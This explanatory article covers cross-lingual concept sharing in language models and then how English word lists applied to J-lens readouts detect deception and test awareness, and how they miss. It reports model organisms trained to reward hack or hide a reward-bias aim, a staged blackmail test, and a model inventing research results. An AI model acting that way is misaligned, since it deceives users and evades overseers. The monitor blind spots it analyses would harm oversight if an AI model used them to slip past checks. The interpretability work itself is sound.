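They gave the model two translation prompts, each with five solved examples. The source prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word, such as "Buch" ("book"), and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as "citron" ("lemon"). Normally the model answers "libro" and 柠檬. The researchers took the activation at the final position of the source prompt, after layer $j$, and put it in the same place in the target prompt:

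$$h_n^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_m^{(j)}(S)$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the source and target prompts, and $m$ and $n$ are their final positions. The layers after $j$ then completed the target prompt using the activation from the source prompt. The researchers repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Patched layer | Typical answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon (target prompt) | Chinese (target prompt) |
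| 12–16 | limone | Lemon (target prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |
| 17–31 | libro | Book (source prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |

The model answered "limone", which neither prompt asks for, because around layer 12 the borrowed activation contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the word to translate. The later layers took "lemon" from earlier in the target prompt. A few layers later, the activation also contained the concept, and the model answered "libro". The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study by Fierro and colleagues on factual questions, where the concept appeared before the language.

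Two explanations fit these results. Llama-2 may have one concept of a book for all languages and represent the output language separately. Or it may have a German "book", a French "book" and so on, each inseparable from its language, and translate between each pair of languages separately. With five languages, the second explanation would require 20 translation procedures, one for each ordered pair, while a common concept would need five, one for each output language.

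To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated, where they expected the model to store the concept, and replaced the activation there at layer $j$ and every later layer. With a single source prompt, putting the activation for "Buch" in place of the one for "citron" made the model write the Chinese word for "book", provided that the patch began by layer 15. Both explanations allow this. The researchers then took five source prompts for the same concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average of the five activations. If each activation is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$, the average is

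$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i$$

If a model represents concepts separately from languages, averaging its representations across languages should keep the concept intact and blur only the language. If the two are inseparable, the average is a mixture of five different representations, and the translation should get worse. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over several prompts in one pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come merely from smoothing out differences between prompts.

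One of the five source words was already in Chinese, the language of the answer, which could account for part of the gain. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers put an averaged activation into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition in English, Chinese or French, and none of the source prompts for the French definitions contained French. The resulting definitions matched reference definitions about as well as, or slightly better than, those Llama-2 wrote when given the word itself, according to a program that measures similarity of meaning.

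The gain from averaging also appeared in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B. This is good evidence for a shared concept, but only for simple words like "lemon". Dumas and colleagues did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods. Much of what a safety monitor looks for, such as a plan to deceive someone, is also more complicated than the concept of a lemon. The experiments show only that later layers can work with the shared part of an activation, which may also have a language-specific part that matters for other tasks.

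### Following a question through the network

Patching shows at which layer information arrives, but not which computations process it. Circuit tracing approximates parts of a network with "features", which are directions that each tend to respond to one kind of content. It then estimates how strongly each feature affects later ones.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French or Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages. Some represented smallness and others the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question and turned largeness into "big", "grand" or 大. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with those for synonyms, the model gave a synonym, and when they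 replaced the features of one language with those of another, it answered in the second language. English still had some advantage as the default output language.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether this sharing depends on English in the training data. They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Four models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and four had 4 layers. They built the tokenizers from the same evenly balanced set of languages, so that differences between models would come from the training text and not from the vocabulary.

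A cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the output of each layer's feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes one position at a time. It first computes features from the block's input $h_\ell$, and then adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_{k} = \sum_{\ell \leq k} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to k} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{k}$$

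The list $z_\ell$ records how active each feature is, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. Training sets the matrices $W$ and constants $b$, and favours solutions with few active features. $\hat{m}_k$ is the transcoder's estimate of the block's output at layer $k$. A feature can affect a much later layer directly, which makes it easier to follow a computation across the network.

For each feature $f$, the researchers counted the sequences in each language that activated it, converted the counts to shares $p_L(f)$, and calculated how evenly the feature served the five languages:

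$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{L} p_L(f)\log p_L(f)$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and it also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Another model, trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, also had this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features do not need English. The 4-layer models scored about the same in every layer, so the stages may separate only in models with enough layers.

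The overlap between the language-specific features of English and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. The overlap among the other languages was 89%.

Near the output, each language had a few features that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero and added another's, using values from a translated prompt. The other language's word rose substantially in the ranking, so these features evidently help select the output language, but moving the word to first place usually required further changes.

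Their findings for Arabic show that language also matters in the early layers. Even a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model reassembled in its first layers, up to layer 3. A monitor that reads an early layer could therefore detect a concept in English text while the Arabic equivalent is still incomplete at that layer. The circuits for function words such as articles also stayed largely specific to one language, consistent with Schut and colleagues' logit lens findings. All of these models are small, though, and larger ones may have additional mechanisms.

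### Exchanging "big" for "long"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports interventions that used the J-lens to both read and change activations in Anthropic's much larger commercial models.

At each layer, every token $t$ has a J-lens direction $v_t$, which is the token's row in the product $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange a source token $s$ for a target token $t$, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and computed

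$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ finds the amounts $c$ of $v_s$ and $v_t$ whose sum is closest to the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Measuring $h$ against each direction separately would count the shared part twice when the directions overlap, as those of related words can.

For example, suppose an activation contains 3 units of "big" and 0.5 units of "long". The swap subtracts 2.5 units of $v_{\text{big}}$ and adds 2.5 units of $v_{\text{long}}$, which leaves 0.5 units of "big" and 3 of "long". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions does not change. Researchers can multiply the change by a factor $\alpha$ for a stronger effect.

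The researchers applied this to the Chinese antonym prompt from the previous section, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers with 大 ("big"). When they swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"), even though they had specified no Chinese words.

The directions for "big" and 大 may overlap, in which case the swap also removed some 大 directly. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model works out the answer in English and then translates it. The researchers examined a similar problem in English prompts. When they exchanged "spider" for "ant" in the question about the web-spinning animal's legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. If this happened only because the "ant" direction contained some "6", exchanging the animals and exchanging the numbers should take effect at the same depth. Across the successful trials, exchanging the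 intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier. This makes overlap an unlikely explanation for those questions, but it is more plausible for "big" and 大, which have much more in common than "ant" and "6".

Such an overlap would be evidence for sharing, because it would mean that one direction raises the scores of both the English and the Chinese word. The swap therefore shows that something the lens labels "big" contributes to the Chinese answer, but it doesn't show whether that something is the English word or a concept that both words describe.

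The Chinese prompt is a single example. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Success depended heavily on the subject. Swapping one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words worked in none of 48. Failures were most common where the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout, so a failed swap may mean only that the lens has the wrong direction for that concept.

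The researchers also averaged a model's activations on prompts about a concept and split the result into a readable part, which a combination of 16 J-lens directions could describe, and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in another item's readable part moved that item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead, with a change of equal size, did so in only 5%.

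### When swapping "Spanish" for "French" has no effect

The clearest evidence that a readout can contain a word the model is not using comes from an experiment on language. The researchers gave the model a short passage whose language was obvious but never named, followed by a task. In the example below, the passage was in Spanish, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at every token of the question.

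| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

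For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. The model still detected it, even though the swap had replaced "Spanish" with "French".

When the experiment was repeated on eight passages, answers that required naming the language or reasoning about it followed the swap in nearly every trial. The swap had little effect when the task was to continue the passage or detect a change. Yet the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so someone looking only at the readout could not have known when the name affected the answer.

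The model therefore seems to use a readable label when it reasons about the language, and something else when it writes in it. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the activations for the passage were still Spanish, and the model may have used those to continue. That would explain how it managed without the label, but the experiment does not show where the other information is. It may be in the late features that Harrasse and colleagues found, although they found them in far smaller models.

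Another case suggests that the J-lens can miss language information. A user wrote to Claude Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka alone at three in the morning, and the model replied entirely in Russian. A different tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model represented the user as Russian before it had read the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no tokens specific to Russian at those positions. The description may be wrong, since such tools sometimes invent details. If it is right, a monitor that looked for "Russian" in the J-lens readout would have missed the first sign of the switch.

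### One direction for several forms of "limit"

Swaps start with a word and test its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without reference to words, and researchers then check which words they correspond to. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. The Anthropic paper used a dictionary of one million features for the layer halfway through the model.

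To see which words a feature favours, the researchers multiplied its direction $d$ by the J-lens matrices, which gives a score $s_t = v_t^{\top}d$ for every token. They then measured how much a few tokens stand out from the others, using the excess kurtosis of the scores:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average}_t\big[(s_t - \bar{s})^4\big]}{\big(\text{average}_t\big[(s_t - \bar{s})^2\big]\big)^2} - 3$$

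Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A bell-shaped distribution has a $\kappa$ of 0. A few extremely high scores make $\kappa$ large because the fourth power gives them great weight.

The researchers describe one feature as representing numeric constraints and ranges. Its $\kappa$ is 20.9, higher than that of about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens include "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím", the beginning of the Spanish "límite". It is active on phrases like "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write "limit" in any language. The feature thus represents an idea that several words can express, before the model has chosen one of them.

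A monitor could measure the activation along such a feature's direction, which covers every form, or look for the listed words in a readout. The second method works if just one of the forms scores highly, so a list with "limit" would probably work here. But an exact match for "limit" would miss a readout in which only "lím" ranks near the top.

The example shows that the feature points towards words in several languages, but not that it responds to text in several languages, because the researchers quote only English phrases. Most features also have no readable words. For example, a feature for the loop variable in a piece of code has a $\kappa$ of 0.3, and its top tokens are unrelated to its apparent meaning. Even at the layers with the most readable features, only about 15% of the dictionary's features are readable, once the researchers exclude those that mainly predict the next token.

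### Models that appear to keep languages apart

Not every study finds that the middle layers bring languages together. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, studied three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from three collections, the largest of which covers 122 languages. At regular intervals through the layers, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question with that of the same choices in English:

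$$r_\ell = \log\frac{p_\ell(\text{choices in the question's language})}{p_\ell(\text{choices in English})}$$

A positive value means that the layer is closer to the question's language, and a negative value means that it is closer to English.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Qwen 2.5 3B, the middle layers favoured English, as in Llama-2. But Gemma 2 27B favoured the question's language from layer 22 onwards, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B also came to favour it. The researchers conclude that larger models tend to use separate "subspaces", or sets of directions, for different languages. Size alone cannot explain the pattern, however, because Qwen 2.5 7B favoured the question's language while the larger Gemma 2 9B favoured English.

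They also plotted activations for 50 questions in parallel translations, using principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most. In Gemma 2 9B, most languages came together between layers 18 and 38. Yoruba, a West African language with little training data, moved towards the others last and stayed separate. In the 27B model, the languages overlapped only partly between layers 14 and 26, then formed tighter, separate groups.

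Lim and colleagues went on to test the smaller models' shared space with an intervention. For each language $m$, they calculated the average difference between activations for English questions and for their translations, and added a multiple of it while the model processed new questions:

$$v_m = \text{average}\big[h(q_{\text{en}}) - h(q_m)\big], \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \gamma v_m$$

With $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, Gemma 2 2B answered more questions correctly and agreed more often with its own answers in English. A negative $\gamma$ made the model perform worse. The method helped larger models less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B, on two of the three collections, greater agreement with English could come with lower accuracy. This is consistent with larger models depending less on a shared space. But as the researchers point out, larger models also have less room for improvement, and adding one fixed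 direction may be too simple a change for them.

These results seem to contradict those of Schut and colleagues, who found English equivalents for most Mandarin words inside Gemma-2-27B. But Schut and colleagues counted an English word if it appeared at all, while Lim and colleagues compared total probabilities. The multiple-choice prompts also contained the answer choices in the question's language but not in English, so a model preparing to copy from the prompt would favour the question's language, whatever form its concepts took. The logit lens's tilt towards English cannot explain the result, because it would favour English over the question's language.

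The plots do not rule out shared concepts either. Principal component analysis shows where activations differ most, and the language of a text may account for most of the variation while a smaller part carries its meaning. In Anthropic's experiments, 6% to 7% of the variance was enough to determine most of the answers. The study gives good reason to doubt that English words will dominate the readout of every large model. Poor results in low-resource languages such as Yoruba also suggest that some languages connect only weakly to whatever concepts are shared.

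### What is shared, and in which models

The interventions support a shared representation for simple concepts, with language-specific processing before and after it.

| Part of the process | Shared or language-specific | Models with the clearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling words from fragments | Language-specific, especially in early layers | Small GPT-2-style models |
| Meaning of common words | Largely shared | Llama-2 and 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5, Aya 23, Claude |
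| Choice of output language | Separable from the concept | Llama-2 7B, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Function words and final wording | Mostly language-specific | Llama-3.1, Aya-23, small GPT-2-style models |
| Words closest to the middle layers | Varies by model | English in Gemma 2 9B; the question's language in Gemma 2 27B |

The second and last rows can both be true of the same model, because several languages may share a concept while its nearest word depends on the prompt, the training data or the lens. Patching could settle whether this is true of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B, but Dumas and colleagues tested only the smallest Gemma 2 and an earlier Qwen. The evidence for separate subspaces in the two larger models still comes mainly from readouts and plots, which are weaker evidence than the interventions on Llama-2 and Claude.

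When several languages share a concept, a monitor could use one direction to detect it in all of them. But none of these experiments tested a concept like deception in a low-resource language, and even when a direction is shared, its English label may not rank highly enough for a word list to find it.

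## How an English word list monitors activations, and how it misses

Once someone has computed the lens, it is easy to build a monitor that checks its readouts against a list of words. Anthropic's researchers built several for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the J-lens. These monitors gave strong signals, but the word lists printed in the paper are in English, and some of its readouts also contain Chinese words, which an English list ignores.

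All of these monitors use the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, where the J-lens is most informative.

### Deception words on ordinary coding requests

One experiment used a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test ways of detecting misbehaviour. This one had learned to "reward hack", or collect the reward for a coding task without properly doing it, and had then begun to misbehave in other ways. The researchers compared versions of the model from four points in its training.

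| Training so far | Deception words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
| Synthetic documents describing reward hacks | Many |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Most |
| Documents, coding tasks, then safety training | Fewer, but still present |

They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. At the start of the reply, a program counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer were on a list $D$, which contained "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants:

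$$C = \sum_{\ell} \big|\,\text{top}_{10}(h_\ell) \cap D\,\big|$$

One prompt asked for a program to check credit-card numbers with the Luhn algorithm, a standard method for catching mistyped digits. The readout of the baseline version contained "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three versions, "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately" dominated. None of these words appeared in the baseline's readout for the same prompt, which suggests that the subject of credit cards alone does not explain a word like "fraud". Someone monitoring a commercial model usually has no clean version to compare it with, and would find it harder to rule out that explanation.

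The strength of the signal also depended on where the researchers measured it. They took readings at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the reply to begin with it, and across the first 20 tokens of a free reply. The signal was strongest at "I" and weaker in the free replies. On prompts unrelated to coding, no version gave a signal, which fits a model that misbehaves only on coding tasks. A monitor that sampled only the model's everyday conversations would have found nothing in any language.

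### Looking for "reward" and "bias"

The list for another model organism had only two words. The model's developers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score replies during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model tried to get high scores from these reward models and hid this aim from users.

The researchers gave the misaligned model neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on one of the biases (a recipe for banana bread), and questions about itself. They then checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 tokens at the start of the reply. Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, and most often for requests related to a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The older logit lens found neither word at the same positions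 in the misaligned model, so the same word list would have failed with it.

At Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda was very impressed by this result, since finding the hidden aim had originally taken many researchers a while. But Nanda warned that training a model organism can keep its narrow subject active all the time, which would make the words easier to find than in an ordinary model.

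### A score for test awareness

The third monitor measures whether a model has recognised that it is in a test. It uses log-probabilities instead of ranks:

$$S = \underset{\ell}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\log p_\ell(\text{fictional}) + \log p_\ell(\text{simulation})}{2} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c}\log p_\ell(c)\right]$$

Here $p_\ell(t)$ is the probability that the J-lens gives token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ runs over 100 unrelated control words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". The subtraction has a useful side effect. Softmax turns each token's raw score $s_t$ into a log-probability by subtracting the same quantity from every score:

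$$\log p(t) = s_t - \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$$

The last term cancels when the program subtracts the control words' scores, so the result depends only on how far the raw scores of "fictional" and "simulation" exceed those of the controls, whatever other words the readout contains.

To check the score, the researchers compared it with natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few sentences. A language model then judged whether each description indicated awareness of a test. Across about 94,000 positions in audits of Claude Opus 4.6, this method flagged 198 where Claude had not mentioned a test in its output. The word-list score separated these 198 positions from a sample of 594 others with an AUC of 0.853. A randomly chosen flagged position therefore has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

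AUC differs from recall, and a monitor with a fairly high AUC can still raise many false alarms when true cases are rare. If the scores of the two groups formed bell curves of equal width and the sample were representative, an AUC of 0.853 would allow a recall of about 67% at a false-positive rate of 15%. Over all 94,000 positions, the monitor would raise about 133 correct flags and 14,000 false ones.

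These figures also depend on the autoencoders being correct, and autoencoders can make mistakes. Nanda points out that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so their agreement only partly supports each one.

Three further checks did not depend on the autoencoders' output. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the score on all six sets of evaluations tried, and steering it towards ordinary conversation lowered the score. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets, with a statistically significant drop on eight. On average, 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and 10 scored higher than real conversations. The remaining evaluations may have been realistic enough not to raise the model's suspicion, or the two words may have failed to detect that suspicion.

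The researchers present this score only as a proof of concept. They note that "fictional" could also score highly in a real conversation about novels, and suggest using more words and having a language model filter out such cases.

### How the researchers chose the words

Two of the lists contain words that fit what the researchers already knew about the model. "Reward" and "bias" describe the aim its developers had implanted, and the deception words suit a model that cheats. The paper does not describe how the deception words, or "fictional" and "simulation", were chosen.

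The researchers used a longer list of 28 tokens to remove test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with tokens that reached the top 20 at some layer and position in six versions of the staged blackmail scenario, and kept those that unambiguously indicated that the situation was artificial. The list includes "fake", "scenario", "dummy" and "sham", fragments such as "hypoth" and "evalu", and both "mock" and "Mock", which are separate tokens.

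With these 28 directions removed from the activations, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The words on the list therefore seem to affect behaviour. Nanda is more cautious, because removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", which could itself affect what it does next.

All 28 tokens are English words or the beginnings of English words. This is unsurprising, since a token could get onto the list only by ranking highly while the model read an English scenario. A word that appears mainly when the model reads Thai or Arabic would never have been a candidate. A few fragments, such as "simul", "artific" and "fals", might match Spanish or French words by accident.

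Another experiment suggests how much a hand-made list can leave out, even in English. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted with a question, and this also made the model more honest when nobody interrupted. They took the tokens whose J-lens scores had risen most and kept those that matched a hand-picked set of words about ethics and reflection. This left 176 tokens for one honesty test and 63 for another.

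| Test (0 = honest, 1 = dishonest) | Original model | After training | After training, listed directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Resisting hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the listed directions undid nearly all of the improvement on the test about fabricated bugs, but only part of it on the test with hidden instructions. The researchers suggest that the rest depends on words outside their list or on changes that the lens does not capture.

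### Chinese words on English prompts

The readout described earlier, in which 假 ("fake") appeared beside English words, came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An AI auditor playing the user told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. At a position inside the fabricated results, 假 ranked near the top with six English words, although the text was in English.

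Another example in the paper is a sparse autoencoder feature that seems to detect fabricated content. It is active on hoax and April Fools' science papers, and on the staged blackmail scenario. Its top tokens are "fake", "fraud", "suspicious", "legitimate" and a Chinese word for "danger". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. Anyone who treated "legitimate" as a reassuring word would misread this feature, so the English entries in a word list need care too.

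The paper may omit other forms. For the figure about the model with the hidden aim, the researchers took the top 20 tokens and removed fragments of Unicode characters that software could not display. Such fragments usually come from non-Latin scripts or emoji. Removing them did not affect the counts of "reward" and "bias", but readers cannot tell whether any belonged to another language's word for "reward".

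The clearest cases come from the replication in Nanda's review. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They averaged over only 25 passages, mainly from the Pile, a mostly English text collection. When the model read an English line about a drummer boy that might be verse, the readout contained 什么意思 ("what does this mean"). This token and three similar Chinese ones also appeared on crossword clues, jokes and other ambiguous English text. They largely disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:".

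Steering the model away from these tokens also changed its answers. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but with the steering it listed the health benefits of eggs. Steering away from random tokens had little or no effect. But removing the Chinese directions generally had no effect either, so the evidence that the model uses them is incomplete.

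Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda suggests that this lets the lens show concepts that no single English token can express. If so, a translated English list would miss some of the most informative Chinese entries, because they have no English counterpart. None of the tokens in the replication indicates deception or danger, but they show that a Chinese model's assessment of an English prompt can appear in the lens as Chinese.

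### When another language's word scores instead

In the simplest case, an English list can miss a concept because the activation points towards a word for it in another language. Whether the English word still scores high depends on the angle between the two words' directions.

For example, suppose that every J-lens direction has length 1 and that an activation consists of 20 units along the direction for 假. These numbers are invented. The raw score of "fake" is

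$$s_{\text{fake}} = v_{\text{fake}}^{\top}\,(20\,v_{假}) = 20\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A monitor that flags raw scores above 8 would give these results:

| Cosine between "fake" and 假 | Score of 假 | Score of "fake" | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | No |

With a cosine of 0.6, the English list works even though the activation contains only the Chinese word. With a cosine of 0.1, lowering the threshold below 2 would catch the case but also flag many unrelated words that point slightly in the same direction.

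A monitor that counts words in the top ten may also miss a word that scores 12, because other Chinese words for "false" or "forged" could have a cosine above 0.6 with 假 and fill the ten places first. The researchers estimate that about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once in the layers these monitors use, so a top-ten list leaves out more than half of them.

The J-lens paper does not report cosines between translations. Nanda expects them to be substantial, with the two directions differing mainly in a part that represents the language. Nanda also suggests that English words may have slightly longer directions in the unembedding matrix, which would raise their scores and could move them up the ranking. In the example, the direction for "fake" would have to be 1.67 times as long as the one for 假 to match its score at a cosine of 0.6, and ten times as long at 0.1. A small difference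 in length could therefore change which of two words with close scores ranks higher, but could not make up for a very different direction.

### When several forms share the probability

A concept can also appear in several languages at once, so each form gets only part of the probability. The "limit" feature described earlier is one example, and the J-lens paper gives others from its study of translation. The input side of one feature responds to the idea of water, and its top tokens include "water", Portuguese "água", French "eau", Catalan "aigua" and "вод", the beginning of the Russian word.

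If $n$ equal forms share a probability $p$, each has a log-probability of

$$\log\frac{p}{n} = \log p - \log n$$

With four forms, the drop is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The table below shows how this drop affects a monitor that looks for "fake" and subtracts the average log-probability of control words. The numbers are invented, with a threshold of 10 and control words that start at −12.

| Readout | Probability of "fake" | Log-probability | After subtracting controls | Flag |
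|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake" alone has 40% | 40% | −0.92 | 11.08 | Yes |
| "Fake" and three other forms share 40% | 10% | −2.30 | 9.70 | No |
| Three other forms match the original raw score of "fake" | 18% | −1.70 | 11.08 | Yes |

In the second row, the raw score of "fake" has fallen compared with the controls, so the monitor misses the case. In the last row, the raw score of "fake" is unchanged, but the word loses probability to the other forms. The control words lose probability in the same proportion, so the subtraction cancels the loss. A monitor without control words would register a drop of 0.79 and might miss the case.

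A top-ten count would flag all three readouts if every other word scored lower, because four forms with equal scores fill only the first four places. It would start to fail when many forms and synonyms score high enough to push the listed word out of the top ten. One monitor can therefore flag an activation that another monitor using the same word misses.

Adding translations to the list helps only if the monitor combines the words' probabilities sensibly. The test-awareness score averages the log-probabilities of its words. Suppose "fictional" and "simulation" have log-probabilities of −3 and −5 on an English prompt, for an average of −4. Adding two Chinese translations that are both at −11 lowers the average to −7.5, which makes the monitor worse in English. Summing the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this, because an unlikely word then adds almost nothing to the total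 and does not lower it.

### When the word is several tokens long

The J-lens has one direction per token, so a word longer than one token can appear only in pieces. In the blackmail scenario, the readout contained "black" for "blackmail" and "ext", presumably the beginning of "extortion". On a question that required the model to work out "photosynthesis", the lens's closest output was "phot".

The researchers measured this on 126 questions whose unstated intermediate word was one to four tokens long. The J-lens often placed single-token words in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the words got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

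The problem is probably worse in most other languages, because tokenizers keep fewer of their words whole. An English list can include the fragment "black" and accept some false alarms from conversations about colours. In a poorly tokenized language, the equivalent fragment may be a syllable or a single byte, which the person writing the list might not recognise as part of a relevant word.

Phrases are difficult for the same reason. "Prompt injection" appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and a monitor that looks for either alone will also respond to ordinary prompts or medical injections. A program that checks one entry at a time misses the meaning that a person easily gets from reading the two words together.

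### When no word describes the activation well

Sometimes a model has information that does not appear as a recognisable word in any language. The researchers found this when they compared J-lens readouts with linear probes for properties of a text. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Adding "passé" or "pasado" to the word list would not have helped, because the model represented the tense without a word for it.

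Whether a concept's name appears in the readout can depend on the task. When the researchers asked the model to predict the next word of a passage, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. A monitor's recall may therefore depend on what the user asks as well as on the language.

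A test of automated auditing provides a more realistic case. The model saw a reward function that favored even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. An AI investigator had to determine, among other things, whether the model had registered that its answer achieved the hidden goal. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator judged too weak for a firm conclusion. It scored 4.5 out of 10 on the claims about this transcript with the J-lens, and 10 with natural-language autoencoders. However, the autoencoders had also supplied the correct answers for the test.

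The readout included "reward", so a list containing that word might have flagged it. But the concern was how the answer, the reward and the user's request were related, which a list of separate words cannot express. A Chinese or Arabic list would have had the same limitation.

### How well English lists may work in practice

English words are still a reasonable place to start, at least for models like Claude. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out a Chinese antonym, "big" and "bigger" appeared alongside the Chinese answer. Schut and colleagues found a similar tendency in four other models, mainly for nouns and verbs. Nanda also takes the J-lens results as a sign that Claude represents things in English by default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English.

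A good list also has some redundancy. In their instructions to an automated investigator, Anthropic's researchers noted that one idea can surface as many related words, and recommended looking for the whole family. A monitor that counts matches can miss "fake" and still find "fraud" or "trick". If every English word has some chance of appearing for a Chinese prompt, a list of 28 tokens should work better than a list of two. The advantage is smaller if the words tend to appear and disappear together, as they would if the model's whole readout had shifted to Chinese.

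The J-lens paper does not report how often its monitors detect deception or test awareness in each input language, and its example prompts for them are in English. No other published study appears to have measured this for a word list applied to J-lens readouts. The claim that English lists miss more cases in other languages is therefore an inference from how the lens works, the Chinese tokens in the readouts, and other research on latent language. The inference is fairly strong for models like Qwen, whose readouts contain Chinese even for English prompts. For Claude, an English list could miss only slightly more cases in Chinese or French than in English, and many more in a language the model has seen less often.

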